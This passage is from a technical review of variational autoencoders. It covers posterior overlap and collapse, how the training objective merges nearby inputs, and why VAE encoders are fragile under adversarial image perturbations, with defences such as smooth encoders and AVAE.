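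Mutual information is an average, though, so it can stay high even when some inputs share a posterior. If every image had exactly the same posterior as one other image and no overlap with the rest, the mutual information would fall by only 0.69 nats. The 10.67 nats measured with 20 dimensions could occur even if almost half of the images shared a posterior in such pairs. More generally, Mathieu and colleagues pointed out that mutual information does not distinguish heavy overlap with a few inputs from slight overlap with many. Exact pairs are unlikely in practice, however. Mathieu and colleagues report that, in their experience, the posteriors of two randomly chosen inputs rarely overlap noticeably, and their means usually lie many standard deviations apart.

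### What a matched aggregate posterior implies

The main reason to match the aggregate posterior to the prior is that codes drawn from the prior then fall where the decoder has been trained, so it is more likely to turn them into realistic images. One could also get this match by changing the prior. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) notes that the aggregate posterior is the best prior for a given encoder. Hoffman and Johnson made the same observation, but warned that using it as the prior takes a lot of computation and could lead to overfitting.

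The average posterior can match the prior even when many inputs share the same posterior. The technical report version, *InfoVAE* (2017), shows this with a construction it uses for another purpose. The construction divides the code space into ten regions of equal probability under the prior, and the training inputs into ten groups of equal size. Each group is assigned one region, and every input in the group has the same posterior, which is the prior restricted to that region. The ten posteriors average to exactly the prior. With 60,000 images, 6,000 share each posterior, and the images in a group need not look alike.

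A Gaussian encoder cannot produce posteriors with such sharp edges, but its aggregate posterior can still match the prior. If every posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the means are distributed over a very large dataset like a Gaussian with variance 0.99, the aggregate posterior is a Gaussian with variance 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, which is the prior. This remains true if the encoder gives pairs of unlike inputs the same mean, as long as the overall distribution of means stays the same. The aggregate posterior can also match the prior perfectly when the encoder is very sensitive and gives similar inputs distant means.

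A matched aggregate posterior does not determine what each dimension of the code represents either. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) examines several kinds of autoencoder that match the prior closely. Matching does not encourage these models to align factors of variation, such as an object's size or position, with separate code dimensions. One reason to expect this is that a standard Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation.

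### Codes with almost no noise

Willetts and colleagues argued that a VAE becomes vulnerable when its posteriors are too narrow. If encoding adds almost no noise, every training image has its own code, and the decoder can reconstruct the image from that code without ambiguity. Good reconstruction then no longer requires neighbouring codes to stand for similar images. A sufficiently powerful decoder could produce a shoe at one code and a shirt at another just beside it. The encoder and decoder would then act as a lookup table whose entries are in arbitrary order.

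Noise discourages this arrangement. If the posteriors of the shoe and the shirt overlap, the decoder sometimes receives the same code for both and has to output a compromise between them. The compromise adds less reconstruction error when the images are similar, so training tends to place similar images near one another. Mathieu and colleagues therefore treat moderate overlap as necessary for a VAE, since the code becomes a lookup table if there is too little overlap and carries no information if there is too much.

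According to Willetts and colleagues, a lookup table is easy to attack because a small change to the input can move the code a long way, and a small change to the code can alter the reconstruction completely. The objective permits such networks when the noise is very low, and the variance penalty of 2.3 nats per tenfold reduction does little to prevent them. This doesn't mean training must produce one, and real encoders and decoders are often smoother than the objective requires.

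Two images can have neighbouring codes without sharing a posterior. With very little noise, their means can lie close together but many standard deviations apart, and a decoder that changes sharply between them can return entirely different pictures. An attacker then has to place the altered input's code very precisely to obtain the target's reconstruction. Low noise can therefore make the code easier to move but a given target harder to match. Most of the lookup-table argument concerns the code's sensitivity to the input rather than overlap between posteriors.

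Narrow posteriors also leave gaps in the aggregate posterior, which are regions of code space that no training input reaches. For example, suppose a two-dimensional code has 60,000 posteriors, each covering the disc within two standard deviations of its mean. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the discs can cover at most 4% of the area that contains 95% of the prior's probability. At 0.01, their combined area is four times that region's area, so they could fill it. In higher dimensions, they cannot fill the space. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 20 dimensions, 60,000 posteriors can occupy no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ of the prior's typical volume. Training places no direct constraint on what the decoder produces in the gaps, and Willetts and colleagues suggested that an attacker can exploit them.

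### A higher ELBO can mean worse inference

Maximising the whole objective does not rule out such extremes. The ELBO equals log p(x) minus the divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors, so a model can raise the ELBO while its inference gets worse, provided log p(x) rises by more than the divergence does. Zhao and colleagues proved that this can continue without limit in a very small case.

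The training data are the numbers 1 and −1, and the code has one dimension. The encoder maps them to Gaussians with means c and −c and standard deviation σ. The decoder returns a Gaussian centred on 1 for every positive code and on −1 for every negative code, with a variance that is also free to vary. Reconstruction fails only when the noise gives a code the wrong sign. As c/σ grows, such errors become so rare that the decoder's variance can be extremely small, and the reconstruction term rises roughly as c²/(4σ²). The KL term rises only as c²/2 − log σ.

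With c = 2 and σ = 0.1, as in the worked example, the reconstruction term is about 100 nats and the KL term is 3.81. Reducing σ to 0.01 raises the reconstruction term to about 10,000 nats and the KL term to 6.1. The exact posterior for the input 1 hardly changes. It is very nearly the positive half of the prior, because the decoder maps all positive codes to the same output. The divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors grows from 3.1 to 5.4 nats. If c goes to infinity while σ goes to zero, both the ELBO and this divergence become infinite.

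The infinite reward requires a decoder variance that can shrink to zero, so it cannot occur when that variance is fixed or when pixels are black-and-white, since their log-likelihood never exceeds zero. Zhao and colleagues gave a second reason that applies more widely. An input usually has many more dimensions than its code, so the same error per dimension adds much more to the loss in the input than in the code. When a model is not flexible enough to both fit the data and infer accurate posteriors, training tends to favor the fit.

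They also found inaccurate inference in VAEs trained on between 500 and 50,000 black-and-white MNIST images. The aggregate posterior was consistently more spread out than the prior, especially with few training images. With 500 images, the encoder's posteriors for test images were often far from the exact ones. The reconstructions were sharp, but codes drawn from the prior decoded into poor images. Adding a heavily weighted penalty on the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior brought the two close together and made the encoder's posteriors mostly accurate.

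In these experiments, the ordinary objective pushed the posteriors of training inputs too far apart, so it is unlikely to make two dissimilar training images share a posterior. The excess separation also makes the encoder's output a less reliable guide to the exact posterior.

### Is the gap between aggregate posterior and prior the main cause?

In *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, Khan and Storkey (2023) argue that VAEs are vulnerable primarily because of a mismatch between the posterior and the prior, which they call the posterior-prior gap. The reconstruction term favours narrow posteriors, while the prior is broad and smooth, so the encoder fails to fill the prior and leaves regions of low or zero density. A small change to an input can then move its code into one of these regions, where the decoder's output is unconstrained.

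Part of this is well supported, since Hoffman and Johnson measured a gap of 8 to 10 nats in their larger codes, about half of the KL term. The worked example, however, shows that the size of the gap does not determine whether two inputs share a posterior. The inputs are fully separated at a gap of 3.11 nats but share a posterior at gaps of 0, 1.81 and 3.81. Setting every posterior equal to the prior closes the gap entirely and gives the greatest possible overlap.

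The explanation also fits untargeted attacks better than targeted ones. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the reconstruction may well push the code into an empty region, but a successful targeted attack moves the code onto the target's posterior. If the target is a training image, that region is not empty, because the target's posterior is part of the aggregate posterior and the decoder has learned what to produce there. Khan and Storkey studied only untargeted attacks and listed this as a limitation.

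Kuzina and colleagues proposed a similar-sounding hypothesis that avoids this difficulty. They suggested that an attack moves the code to a region where the exact posterior for the altered input has little probability. That region can still be full of other inputs' codes. For example, if an altered shoe still looks like a shoe, its exact posterior assigns low probability to the region containing the codes for shirts, even if those codes fill the prior well.

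Khan and Storkey supported their diagnosis by showing that the encoder became less sensitive when they raised the weight of the KL term or used a training method called mixup to fill the gaps. Neither result isolates the gaps as the cause. A heavier KL term also widens the individual posteriors, and Mathieu and colleagues argued that it acts mainly by making them overlap more. In one of their experiments, where the prior had four separate clusters, too heavy a weight even worsened the match with the prior. Mixup blends pairs of training images and trains the encoder to give each blend a code close to the same blend of the two images' codes. This makes the encoder's output change more evenly between images, which would lower its sensitivity whether or not the gaps mattered.

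The gap could still be a warning sign, since narrow posteriors produce both gaps and the conditions for a lookup table. But an encoder with no gap can still be very sensitive, or give dissimilar inputs the same posterior.

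## Which training inputs the objective merges

If the decoder's noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance v, the best decoder for a given encoder has a simple form, so we can calculate exactly how much overlapping posteriors reduce the reconstruction term.

### The best decoder outputs an average

Let g(z) be the decoder's mean output and x_1 to x_N the training inputs. Apart from a constant, the average reconstruction term is

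−(1/2v) (1/N) Σ_n ∫ q(z|x_n) ‖x_n − g(z)‖² dz.

A flexible enough decoder can choose its output at each code separately. At a code z, the best choice minimises Σ_n q(z|x_n) ‖x_n − g(z)‖², and setting the derivative to zero gives

g(z) = Σ_n w_n(z) x_n, where w_n(z) = q(z|x_n) / Σ_m q(z|x_m).

The weight w_n(z) is the probability that the code z came from input n, if all training inputs are equally likely. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) derived this result and used it to explain blurred reconstructions. The decoder reproduces an input exactly where only that input's posterior covers the code. Where two posteriors cover a code equally, the best output is the midpoint of the two inputs, which for images looks like a double exposure. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) obtains the same average for decoders that give each pixel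 a probability of being white.

Even the best decoder leaves an average squared error at z of

Σ_{n<m} w_n(z) w_m(z) ‖x_n − x_m‖².

Each pair of inputs adds to the error the squared distance between them times the product of their weights. This product is zero at codes where only one of the two posteriors has any density. The total error, averaged over codes and divided by 2v, is the objective's entire penalty for merging inputs.

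If the networks have unlimited capacity and the decoder variance v can shrink, the objective penalises merging too heavily for training inputs to merge. Rezende and Viola showed that the best encoder then gives each of the N training inputs its own region of code space, with probability 1/N under the prior, and that v goes to zero. In *Can VAEs Generate Novel Examples?*, Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues (2018) hypothesised that a VAE with enough capacity decodes a code by retrieving the nearest training example. Training inputs therefore merge only if something keeps noise in the code, such as a fixed decoder variance, a larger weight on the KL term or a network of limited capacity.

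### When two inputs merge

A beta-VAE multiplies the KL term by a weight β, and an ordinary VAE has β = 1. Suppose the training set consists of two inputs a distance D apart. If both posteriors equal the prior, the KL term is zero and the decoder outputs the midpoint for every code. Each input is D/2 from the midpoint, so merging them adds (D/2)²/(2v) = D²/(8v) nats per input to the reconstruction loss.

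Now let the posteriors differ, and write t for w_1 − w_2 at a given code. It is 0 where the code reveals nothing about its input and 1 or −1 where the code identifies it. The squared error at that code is w_1 w_2 D² = (1 − t²)D²/4, so separating the posteriors saves

(D²/8v) E[t²]

compared with full merging, where E averages over the codes of both inputs.

The saving requires information, and the average KL term is never less than the mutual information between inputs and codes. A code with difference t supplies t²/2 + t⁴/12 + … nats about which of the two inputs produced it, which is at least t²/2. The weighted KL term is therefore at least (β/2) E[t²]. If D²/8v is no more than β/2, no encoder can save more than it pays, and merging is optimal. This is the case when

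D ≤ 2√(βv).

The argument holds for posteriors of any shape and codes of any dimension. Beyond this distance, some separation always improves the objective. If the posteriors have means of +m and −m for a very small m, and standard deviations of 1, the reconstruction term falls by approximately D²m²/8v and the weighted KL term is βm²/2. The reduction is larger than the KL term when D exceeds 2√(βv).

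Separation grows gradually from there. The table gives the best arrangement for β = 1 when the posteriors are Gaussians with opposite means and equal variances.

| Distance between the inputs | Cost of full merging (nats) | Best gap between means (standard deviations) | KL term (nats) | Remaining reconstruction cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2√v | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2.5√v | 0.78 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
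| 3√v | 1.13 | 2.8 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 4√v | 2.00 | 3.7 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

At a distance of 2.5√v, the two posteriors still overlap so much that someone guessing the input from a single code would be wrong about one time in six.

The KL term is not the only cause of merging, because maximum likelihood with exact inference merges the two inputs at the same distance as the objective does with β = 1. The model's distribution over inputs is a mixture of Gaussians with variance v, centred on the decoder's outputs. For two points up to 2√v apart, the mixture that maximizes their likelihood is a single Gaussian at their midpoint.

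### Directions with too little variance

Two inputs a distance D apart have variance D²/4 along the line joining them, and they merge when that variance is at most βv. The same rule holds for larger datasets in the linear VAE, which drops directions with variance at most v, or at most βv when the KL term has weight β.

In the earlier linear example, with variances of 4, 1 and 0 and v fixed at 0.25, the code kept the first two directions. With β = 4, βv equals 1, the variance of the second direction, so the code drops that direction too and (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) get the same posterior. Both are ordinary inputs for this data, unlike (1, 1, 10).

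Variance depends on how often inputs differ as well as on how much. If a detail appears in 1% of images and moves an image by a distance D, the variance in that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × D². Starting from a code that ignores the detail, a slight separation therefore improves the objective only when D exceeds about 10√(βv). But if posteriors could take any shape, complete separation would already score higher than merging from about 3.4√(βv). Between these distances the merged solution is only a local optimum, and training that reaches it in small steps can stay there and lose the rare detail.

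Lucas and colleagues found such local optima in the linear model. When v is fixed at too high a value, solutions that ignore some directions become stable, and gradient steps cannot escape them. They proved that the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the log-likelihood, so in the linear case the probabilistic model causes these optima, not the KL term.

### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse is the extreme case of merging, and it can affect single code dimensions or the whole code. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extended the variance rule to nonlinear networks. According to their criterion, the whole code collapses when βv exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. They tested this on small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10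 images (largest eigenvalue 23.78) and on FashionMNIST (22.15). On both datasets, the KL term reached zero close to the predicted value. The code dimensions appeared to collapse one after another as v rose.

The proof assumes Gaussian data and covers only small departures from the collapsed solution. It establishes when that solution is stable, but a stable solution may not be the best one, as the rare detail above illustrates. Li and colleagues also describe a 2025 analysis by Ichikawa and Hukushima, which maps how collapse in a linear beta-VAE depends on the KL weight and the amount of training data.

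Lucas and colleagues measured partial collapse in deep VAEs with 200 code dimensions trained on MNIST. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. About 90% of dimensions collapsed with the variance v fixed at 10, 27% at v = 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. The pattern was less regular for photographs of faces, with 81%, 3%, 33% and zero at the same four values. When the network learned v, the amount of collapse still depended on v's initial value. On MNIST, the learned variances all ended between 1.18 and 1.32, but 74% of dimensions collapsed when training began at v = 10 and only 23% when it began at 0.01.

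Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, traced collapse to the decoder. They call a latent variable non-identifiable if the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of the variable, and they proved that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if this holds. A constant likelihood cancels in Bayes' rule, as with x3 in the linear example, and leaves the prior unchanged, while any other likelihood changes it. The two merged inputs above are an example, because the decoder outputs their midpoint for every code, so the code does not affect their likelihood.

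One of Wang and colleagues' examples resembles the hidden binary variable of Alemi and colleagues. The data form two well-separated clusters, and the model has a two-valued latent variable. A flexible model can reach the maximum likelihood either by using each value to generate one cluster or by using both values to generate the whole mixture. In the second case, the posterior collapses even with exact inference. Wang and colleagues add that the approximate posterior can collapse even when the exact posterior does not, if the encoder's family of distributions is too restrictive.

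The proposed remedy is an injective decoder, in which different codes always produce different distributions over inputs. This rules out complete collapse of the exact posterior, but two different inputs can still share a posterior. For example, the linear decoder with two retained directions is injective, yet it gave (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 10) the same posterior.

### How overlap arranges the code

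Most useful VAEs lie between collapse and full separation. Mathieu and colleagues describe this middle ground in terms of overlap, the range of codes that can represent one input. The noisier the encoder, the more inputs could plausibly have produced a given code. They argue that if each posterior has a single peak, the mutual information between inputs and codes is usually a good measure of overlap, and lower mutual information means more overlap. They found overlap surprisingly hard to define in general.

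They also showed that when the prior and the posteriors are Gaussian, a beta-VAE maximises the ordinary ELBO plus (β − 1)/2 times the log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, up to a rescaling of the code. For β above 1, the extra term rewards broad posteriors wherever their means lie. A larger β therefore favours more overlap without specifying which inputs should overlap.

The objective merges the posteriors of the closest training inputs, because overlap between them adds the least reconstruction error. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument and illustrates it with images of a blurry spot at different positions. A VAE with β = 150 represented the position in two code dimensions, and small steps in the code moved the spot by small amounts. An ordinary VAE spread the position over four dimensions, and its code was also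 mostly smooth, but at some boundaries a small step moved the spot a long way or produced two spots. Rezende and Viola tracked the reconstructions of a small dataset as β rose and saw neighbouring clusters merge at particular values of β.

### Pixel distance and meaning

The distance in all of these formulas is the distance between pixel values. It takes no account of what an image shows.

Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE implementations use a decoder variance v of 1. The two-input rule merges images whose squared distance is at most 4βv, which is then 4 when β = 1. In a 28 by 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, turning k black pixels white gives a squared distance of k, so the rule merges two images that differ in four such pixels, even if those pixels are the decimal point in a price. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 gives a squared distance of 7.84, so the rule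 keeps the original and brightened images separate. At β = 4, the limit rises to 16 such pixels.

Burgess and colleagues measured the order in which information enters a code. They used dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes on black that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. Their simplified model received these factors directly instead of inferring them from the image, and had to reconstruct the image from noisy versions of them. During training they raised the permitted KL term from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only position. They also showed size by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. A code limited to 7 nats would therefore convey an object's position and rough size, but not its shape.

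Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, reproduced this order without training a model. They changed one factor at a time in dSprites and computed the average squared pixel difference, which was about 0.058 for horizontal position, 0.057 for vertical position, 0.025 for size, 0.022 for shape and 0.017 for rotation. In a trained beta-VAE, the distances between codes followed the pixel distances between the images. On this account, VAEs learn distances, and their codes align with factors such as position or size when they do because those factors happen to agree with pixel distance in the usual test datasets.

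To test this, Michlo and colleagues built a dataset in which pixel distance does not reflect how far an object has moved. Each image has three coloured squares, 8 pixels wide, that move on a grid in 8-pixel steps. A square never overlaps its earlier position, so moving it one step changes as many pixels as moving it seven. Pixel distance therefore does not push a VAE to give neighbouring positions nearby codes. The models scored extremely poorly on measures of how well single code dimensions match single factors, and they needed much smaller values of β than on other datasets.

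Smaller steps, which make neighbouring positions overlap, improved the scores. Adding a comparison of blurred images to the loss, without changing the images themselves, also improved the scores. Nearby squares overlap once blurred, so the loss now rose with the distance between them. Changing only the loss rearranged the codes, which is good evidence that the loss's measure of distance determines their arrangement. However, the scores do not directly measure which inputs share a posterior.

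### A ball missing from Pong

A small moving object is an especially bad case. Suppose a ball of four white pixels can be in any of 400 separate places on a black screen, with v = 1 and β = 1. If the code leaves out the ball's position, the best decoder spreads the ball thinly over all 400 places, which adds about 4/2 = 2 nats of reconstruction error. Encoding the exact position requires log 400, or about 6 nats, so the ELBO is higher when the code leaves it out.

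Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, documented such a loss. They trained a VAE with 100 code dimensions on 10,000 frames of the video game Pong and gave a trained game-playing program only the reconstructions. Its average score over 20 games fell from 14 to −8. They explained that the ball is so small that it has little effect on the reconstruction loss. When they weighted each pixel's error by its influence on the program's decisions, the score rose to 4. Adding a penalty for reconstructions that changed the program's output brought it back to 14.

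The KL term alone may not explain this case. Rupprecht and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.0001. If they summed the squared error over all pixels, as their formula indicates, βv was 0.00005, and encoding the ball would have lowered the reconstruction term by much more than it raised the weighted KL term. Limited network capacity or incomplete training probably contributed. *Drama* (2024), which trains a model to generate game frames in sequence, offers some evidence that capacity matters. The smallest version often left the ball out of the game Breakout, and a larger version restored it in most frames. However, the part of the model that predicts the next frame could also have caused the omission.

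A system that uses a VAE's codes can still do its task when they lose an object. In *World Models* (2018), a VAE for the video game Doom did not always reproduce the right number of monsters. A program trained entirely in a simulation built on the VAE's codes still survived about 1,100 time steps in the real game, above the 750 required to solve the task.

### When the meaning changes and the code does not

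Merging can produce an error that Jacobsen and colleagues call an invariance-based adversarial example. This is an input altered so that a human would assign it to a different class, although the network's output, or its activations at a chosen layer, stays exactly the same. In the more familiar perturbation-based kind, the network's output changes even though a human would still assign the input to the same class.

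The same input can be both a perturbation-based and an invariance-based example, depending on which input we compare it with. In a latent-space attack, the altered kitten is a perturbation-based example relative to the original kitten, and it is close to an invariance-based example relative to the target because its code nearly matches the target's.

Jacobsen and colleagues built their examples with an invertible classifier, a network that loses no information until its last step. It turns an image into a long list of numbers and uses only some of them to choose a class. They combined those numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image that looked like the second but received exactly the same class scores as the first. Using gradient descent, they found the same weakness in a standard, non-invertible classifier.

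They attributed the weakness mainly to the training objective, which doesn't reward a classifier for using every feature that identifies a class once a few of them predict the label. A VAE discards features for a different reason. Encoding a feature increases the KL term, and a feature that changes too few pixels, or changes them too rarely, doesn't improve reconstruction enough to offset that increase. The two failures can look the same in a model's inputs and outputs, but a remedy for one may not work for the other.

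Making a network less sensitive to small changes can also make it more invariant. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers were, even when the changes stayed within the size limit used in training.

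## How the encoder behaves away from the training data

Both terms of the ELBO are averages over training images, so training determines what the encoder returns for those images. An attacker's image is almost never one of them, and the encoder's output for it depends on the initial weights and architecture. That output may happen to match the posterior of an unrelated input. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, identified this gap in training as a main cause of the fragility of VAE codes.

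### A VAE small enough to inspect

To study the objective apart from the habits of any particular network, Cemgil and colleagues built a VAE with discrete inputs and codes and replaced both networks with tables. The inputs 1 to N_x lie around a circle, and so do the codes 1 to N_z. The decoder and encoder are

p(x = i | z = j) ∝ exp(cos(2π(m_j − i/N_x)) / v),

q(z = j | x = i) ∝ exp(cos(2π(μ_i − j/N_z)) / σ_i).

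Each distribution has a single peak, like a Gaussian wrapped around the circle. Every code has its own peak position m_j, and every input has its own position μ_i and spread σ_i. The tables can therefore represent any pairing of inputs with codes, as a very large network could. The prior is uniform.

They drew a training sample from a known distribution, counted how often each input occurred, and maximised the ELBO. If input i occurs s_i times among N examples, the average ELBO is

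(1/N) Σ_i s_i ELBO(i).

An input with a count of zero contributes nothing to this sum. Suppose inputs 10 and 12 occur in the sample and input 11 does not. Training adjusts μ_10 and μ_12, but μ_11 gets no gradient, so it keeps its random starting value, which can be anywhere on the circle.

After training, the model fitted the data fairly well. The decoder was smooth, so neighbouring codes produced similar distributions over inputs, but the encoder was not smooth at all and often gave neighbouring inputs unrelated posteriors.

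Under a uniform prior, shuffling the codes would leave the model's distribution over inputs unchanged, so that distribution alone can't explain why the decoder is smooth. Cemgil and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the encoder's noise. Each training input has a single-peaked posterior that covers a range of neighbouring codes, and the decoder has to reconstruct the input from all of them. If the reconstruction error is at most E at two of these codes, the decoder's outputs there are at most 2E apart. The KL term keeps the ranges wide, so together they cover much of the code space.

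Sampling trains the decoder on many codes for each training image, but the encoder gets no comparable training on neighbouring images. Good reconstructions and smooth transitions between generated images are therefore poor evidence that the encoder is reliable.

A table exaggerates the problem because a real encoder uses the same weights for every input, so what it learns at one image affects its output at others. The experiment shows what the objective permits, but only tests on a trained network can show how far it goes wrong.

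### A free coefficient in the linear example

The linear VAE from earlier has the same gap. Its training data vary along x1 and x2, while x3 is always 0. The exact posterior has means 0.484 x1 and 0.866 x2 and ignores x3. A linear encoder, however, has a coefficient for every coordinate, so its first mean is

μ_1 = 0.484 x1 + a x3.

On the training data, a is always multiplied by zero, so every value of a gives the same ELBO. The gradient with respect to a is therefore zero, and a stays at its initial value. Maximising the ELBO makes the encoder match the exact posterior for every training input, but it does not set a to zero. Bayes' rule would, but the encoder never applies it.

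Suppose a started at 0.5. The posterior variances are the same for all inputs, so the means show which inputs share a posterior.

| Input | Exact posterior means | Encoder's means with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.48, 0.87 | 0.48, 0.87 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 1.45, 0.87 | 1.45, 0.87 |
| (1, 1, 1.94) | 0.48, 0.87 | 1.45, 0.87 |
| (1, 1, 10) | 0.48, 0.87 | 5.48, 0.87 |

An attacker who starts from (1, 1, 0) can now obtain the posterior of (3, 1, 0) by changing x3 alone, which was impossible when a was zero. Unlike the sharing that compression causes, this sharing comes only from the encoder's error. The exact posteriors of (1, 1, 1.94) and (3, 1, 0) are well separated, but the encoder gives both inputs the same posterior.

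A change of 1.94 is about as large as changing x1 from 1 to 3, so one free coefficient of this size hardly helps the attacker. But images can have many free coefficients. If 300 coordinates never vary in training and each has a coefficient of size 0.05, changing every one of them by about 0.065 in the right direction has the same effect as the single change of 1.94.

### What else restrains the encoder

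Real data are rarely constant in any direction, and even a little variation in x3 makes zero the best value of a. If x3 has standard deviation s in the data, a non-zero a lowers the average ELBO by 8a²s² nats, the divergence it adds between the approximate and exact posteriors. But with s = 0.01 and a = 0.5, the reduction is only 0.0002 nats, and plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 would take more than 400,000 steps to halve a. Optimisers that enlarge small gradients, such as Adam, would do so sooner. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs would make the gradient about 100 times larger.

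Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also drives a to zero, because no gradient from the data opposes it. But in a deep network, the weights that determine the response to an unfamiliar image also encode the training images, so weight decay cannot remove that response without affecting how the training images are encoded.

The encoder's architecture also affects how it responds to unfamiliar inputs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, so a pixel that never varies in training still passes through filters trained on other parts of the image. This makes the encoder's response much less arbitrary, but not necessarily correct. On MNIST, Cemgil and colleagues found convolutional networks somewhat more robust than fully connected ones, but an ordinary VAE was fragile with either.

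### Encoding the model's own samples

Cemgil and colleagues showed in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that the encoder often does poorly even on images that its own decoder produces. They encoded a ColorMNIST image (a handwritten digit in one of seven colours), decoded the code, encoded the result and repeated the cycle. With an ordinary VAE, the images drifted away from the original. If the encoder and decoder were consistent, the encoder would map each decoded image back to roughly the code that produced it.

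Even the global maximum of the ELBO would not ensure that the encoder maps the decoder's outputs back to the codes that produced them. Maximising the ELBO is equivalent to minimising the divergence between two joint distributions over inputs and codes. One draws an input from the training set and encodes it, and the other draws a code from the prior and decodes it. The first contains only training inputs, so even a perfect match determines the encoder only for those inputs, and the decoder also produces others. Cemgil and colleagues examined this in a discrete model like the one above. The two distributions matched closely on the training inputs, but weighting the encoder by the model's own distribution over inputs showed that it mapped inputs the decoder was likely to produce to unrelated codes.

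In the linear example, the decoder adds noise of variance 0.25 to every coordinate, including x3, so nearly all of its samples lie off the plane that contains the training data. With a = 0.5, this noise shifts the encoder's first mean by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25, equal to the posterior's standard deviation. The average divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors is 0 nats on the training data and 0.5 nats on the model's samples.

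### Two ways to train the encoder off the data

Both remedies train the encoder, but not the decoder, on extra inputs, because adding altered images to the training set would also train the decoder to generate them.

The remedy in the first of the two works is to train a smooth encoder using attacks. For each training image x, the method searches for the altered image x′ whose posterior is furthest from that of x, with no pixel changed by more than a set radius. It uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a gradient step and moves the result back inside this limit. The loss penalizes the distance between the two posteriors, while the reconstruction term still uses only x.

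The penalty is a form of Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For one-dimensional Gaussians, its basic squared form is (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)². Unlike the KL divergence, it does not divide the gap between the means by the variance. A smooth encoder therefore keeps the codes of similar images close together, but if the posteriors are narrow, the codes may still be many standard deviations apart.

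The Autoencoding VAE (AVAE) does not use attacks in training. It encodes a training image, samples a code z, decodes it to a new image, and encodes that image to obtain a second code z′. An extra term in the objective increases with the likelihood of z′ under a Gaussian with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is a constant just below 1. At ρ = 0.975, a difference of 1 between z′ and ρz in any dimension lowers this term by about 10 nats. Another term favors broad posteriors for the generated images.

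To compare the methods, Cemgil and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its means to recognise ColorMNIST digits. They then attacked the encoder and classifier together. The table gives the percentage of test images that the classifier still labelled correctly. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Training time relative to VAE |
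|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at radius 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at radius 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 4 |
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary VAE with AVAE training added afterwards | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 1.5 |

Kuzina and colleagues trained their own ordinary VAE, which scored 100%, 4% and 2%, so the weakness does not depend on one implementation. The smooth encoder's protection ended abruptly beyond its training radius. AVAE's protection declined more gradually, even though its training included no attacks.

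The encoder's robustness depends heavily on which extra inputs it is trained on. Training the smooth encoder on randomly changed inputs instead of attacks improved its robustness only a little. A random change seldom points in the few directions in which the encoder's output changes fastest.

The results on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, are more mixed. In the smooth-encoder experiments, Cemgil and colleagues trained 17 classifiers for attributes such as baldness and attacked them at radius 0.1. With an ordinary VAE, accuracy under attack fell to zero on all 17. With a smooth encoder, it was 86.5% for baldness and 84.4% for moustaches, but only 1.1% for smiling, 0.7% for gender and 0.6% for lipstick. Smiling, gender and lipstick divide the faces fairly evenly, while few faces are bald or have a moustache. A classifier that almost always predicts "no" for a rare attribute is accurate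 and hard to attack, so the high figures probably overstate how much the codes improved. AVAE showed the same pattern, with 91.5% for moustaches and 3.6% for smiling.

An attack on the ordinary VAE's moustache classifier added a pattern with no visible structure to the image. The corresponding attack on the smooth encoder visibly drew a beard on the face, and the reconstruction had a beard and a moustache. In another attack on the ordinary VAE, the reconstruction showed a clearly different person. Cemgil and colleagues observed that attacked codes nearly always decoded to plausible faces, which suggests that the encoder had placed them in regions where the decoder was well trained. By contrast, *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a study of VAEs as detectors of unusual inputs, reports that adversarial examples mostly land in empty regions of the code space. Both can happen, but a code that lands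 among other faces' codes is closer to what a targeted attack requires.

These experiments attacked classifiers without choosing a target posterior, so the accuracies do not directly measure resistance to targeted attacks. A smoother encoder should hinder those too, because the code must move just as far but each change to the image moves it less. The accuracies also depend on the strength of the attack. Cemgil and colleagues found much higher accuracies for the smooth encoder under weaker attacks, so a stronger attack than theirs might lower the accuracies further.

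### A disputed reconstruction error

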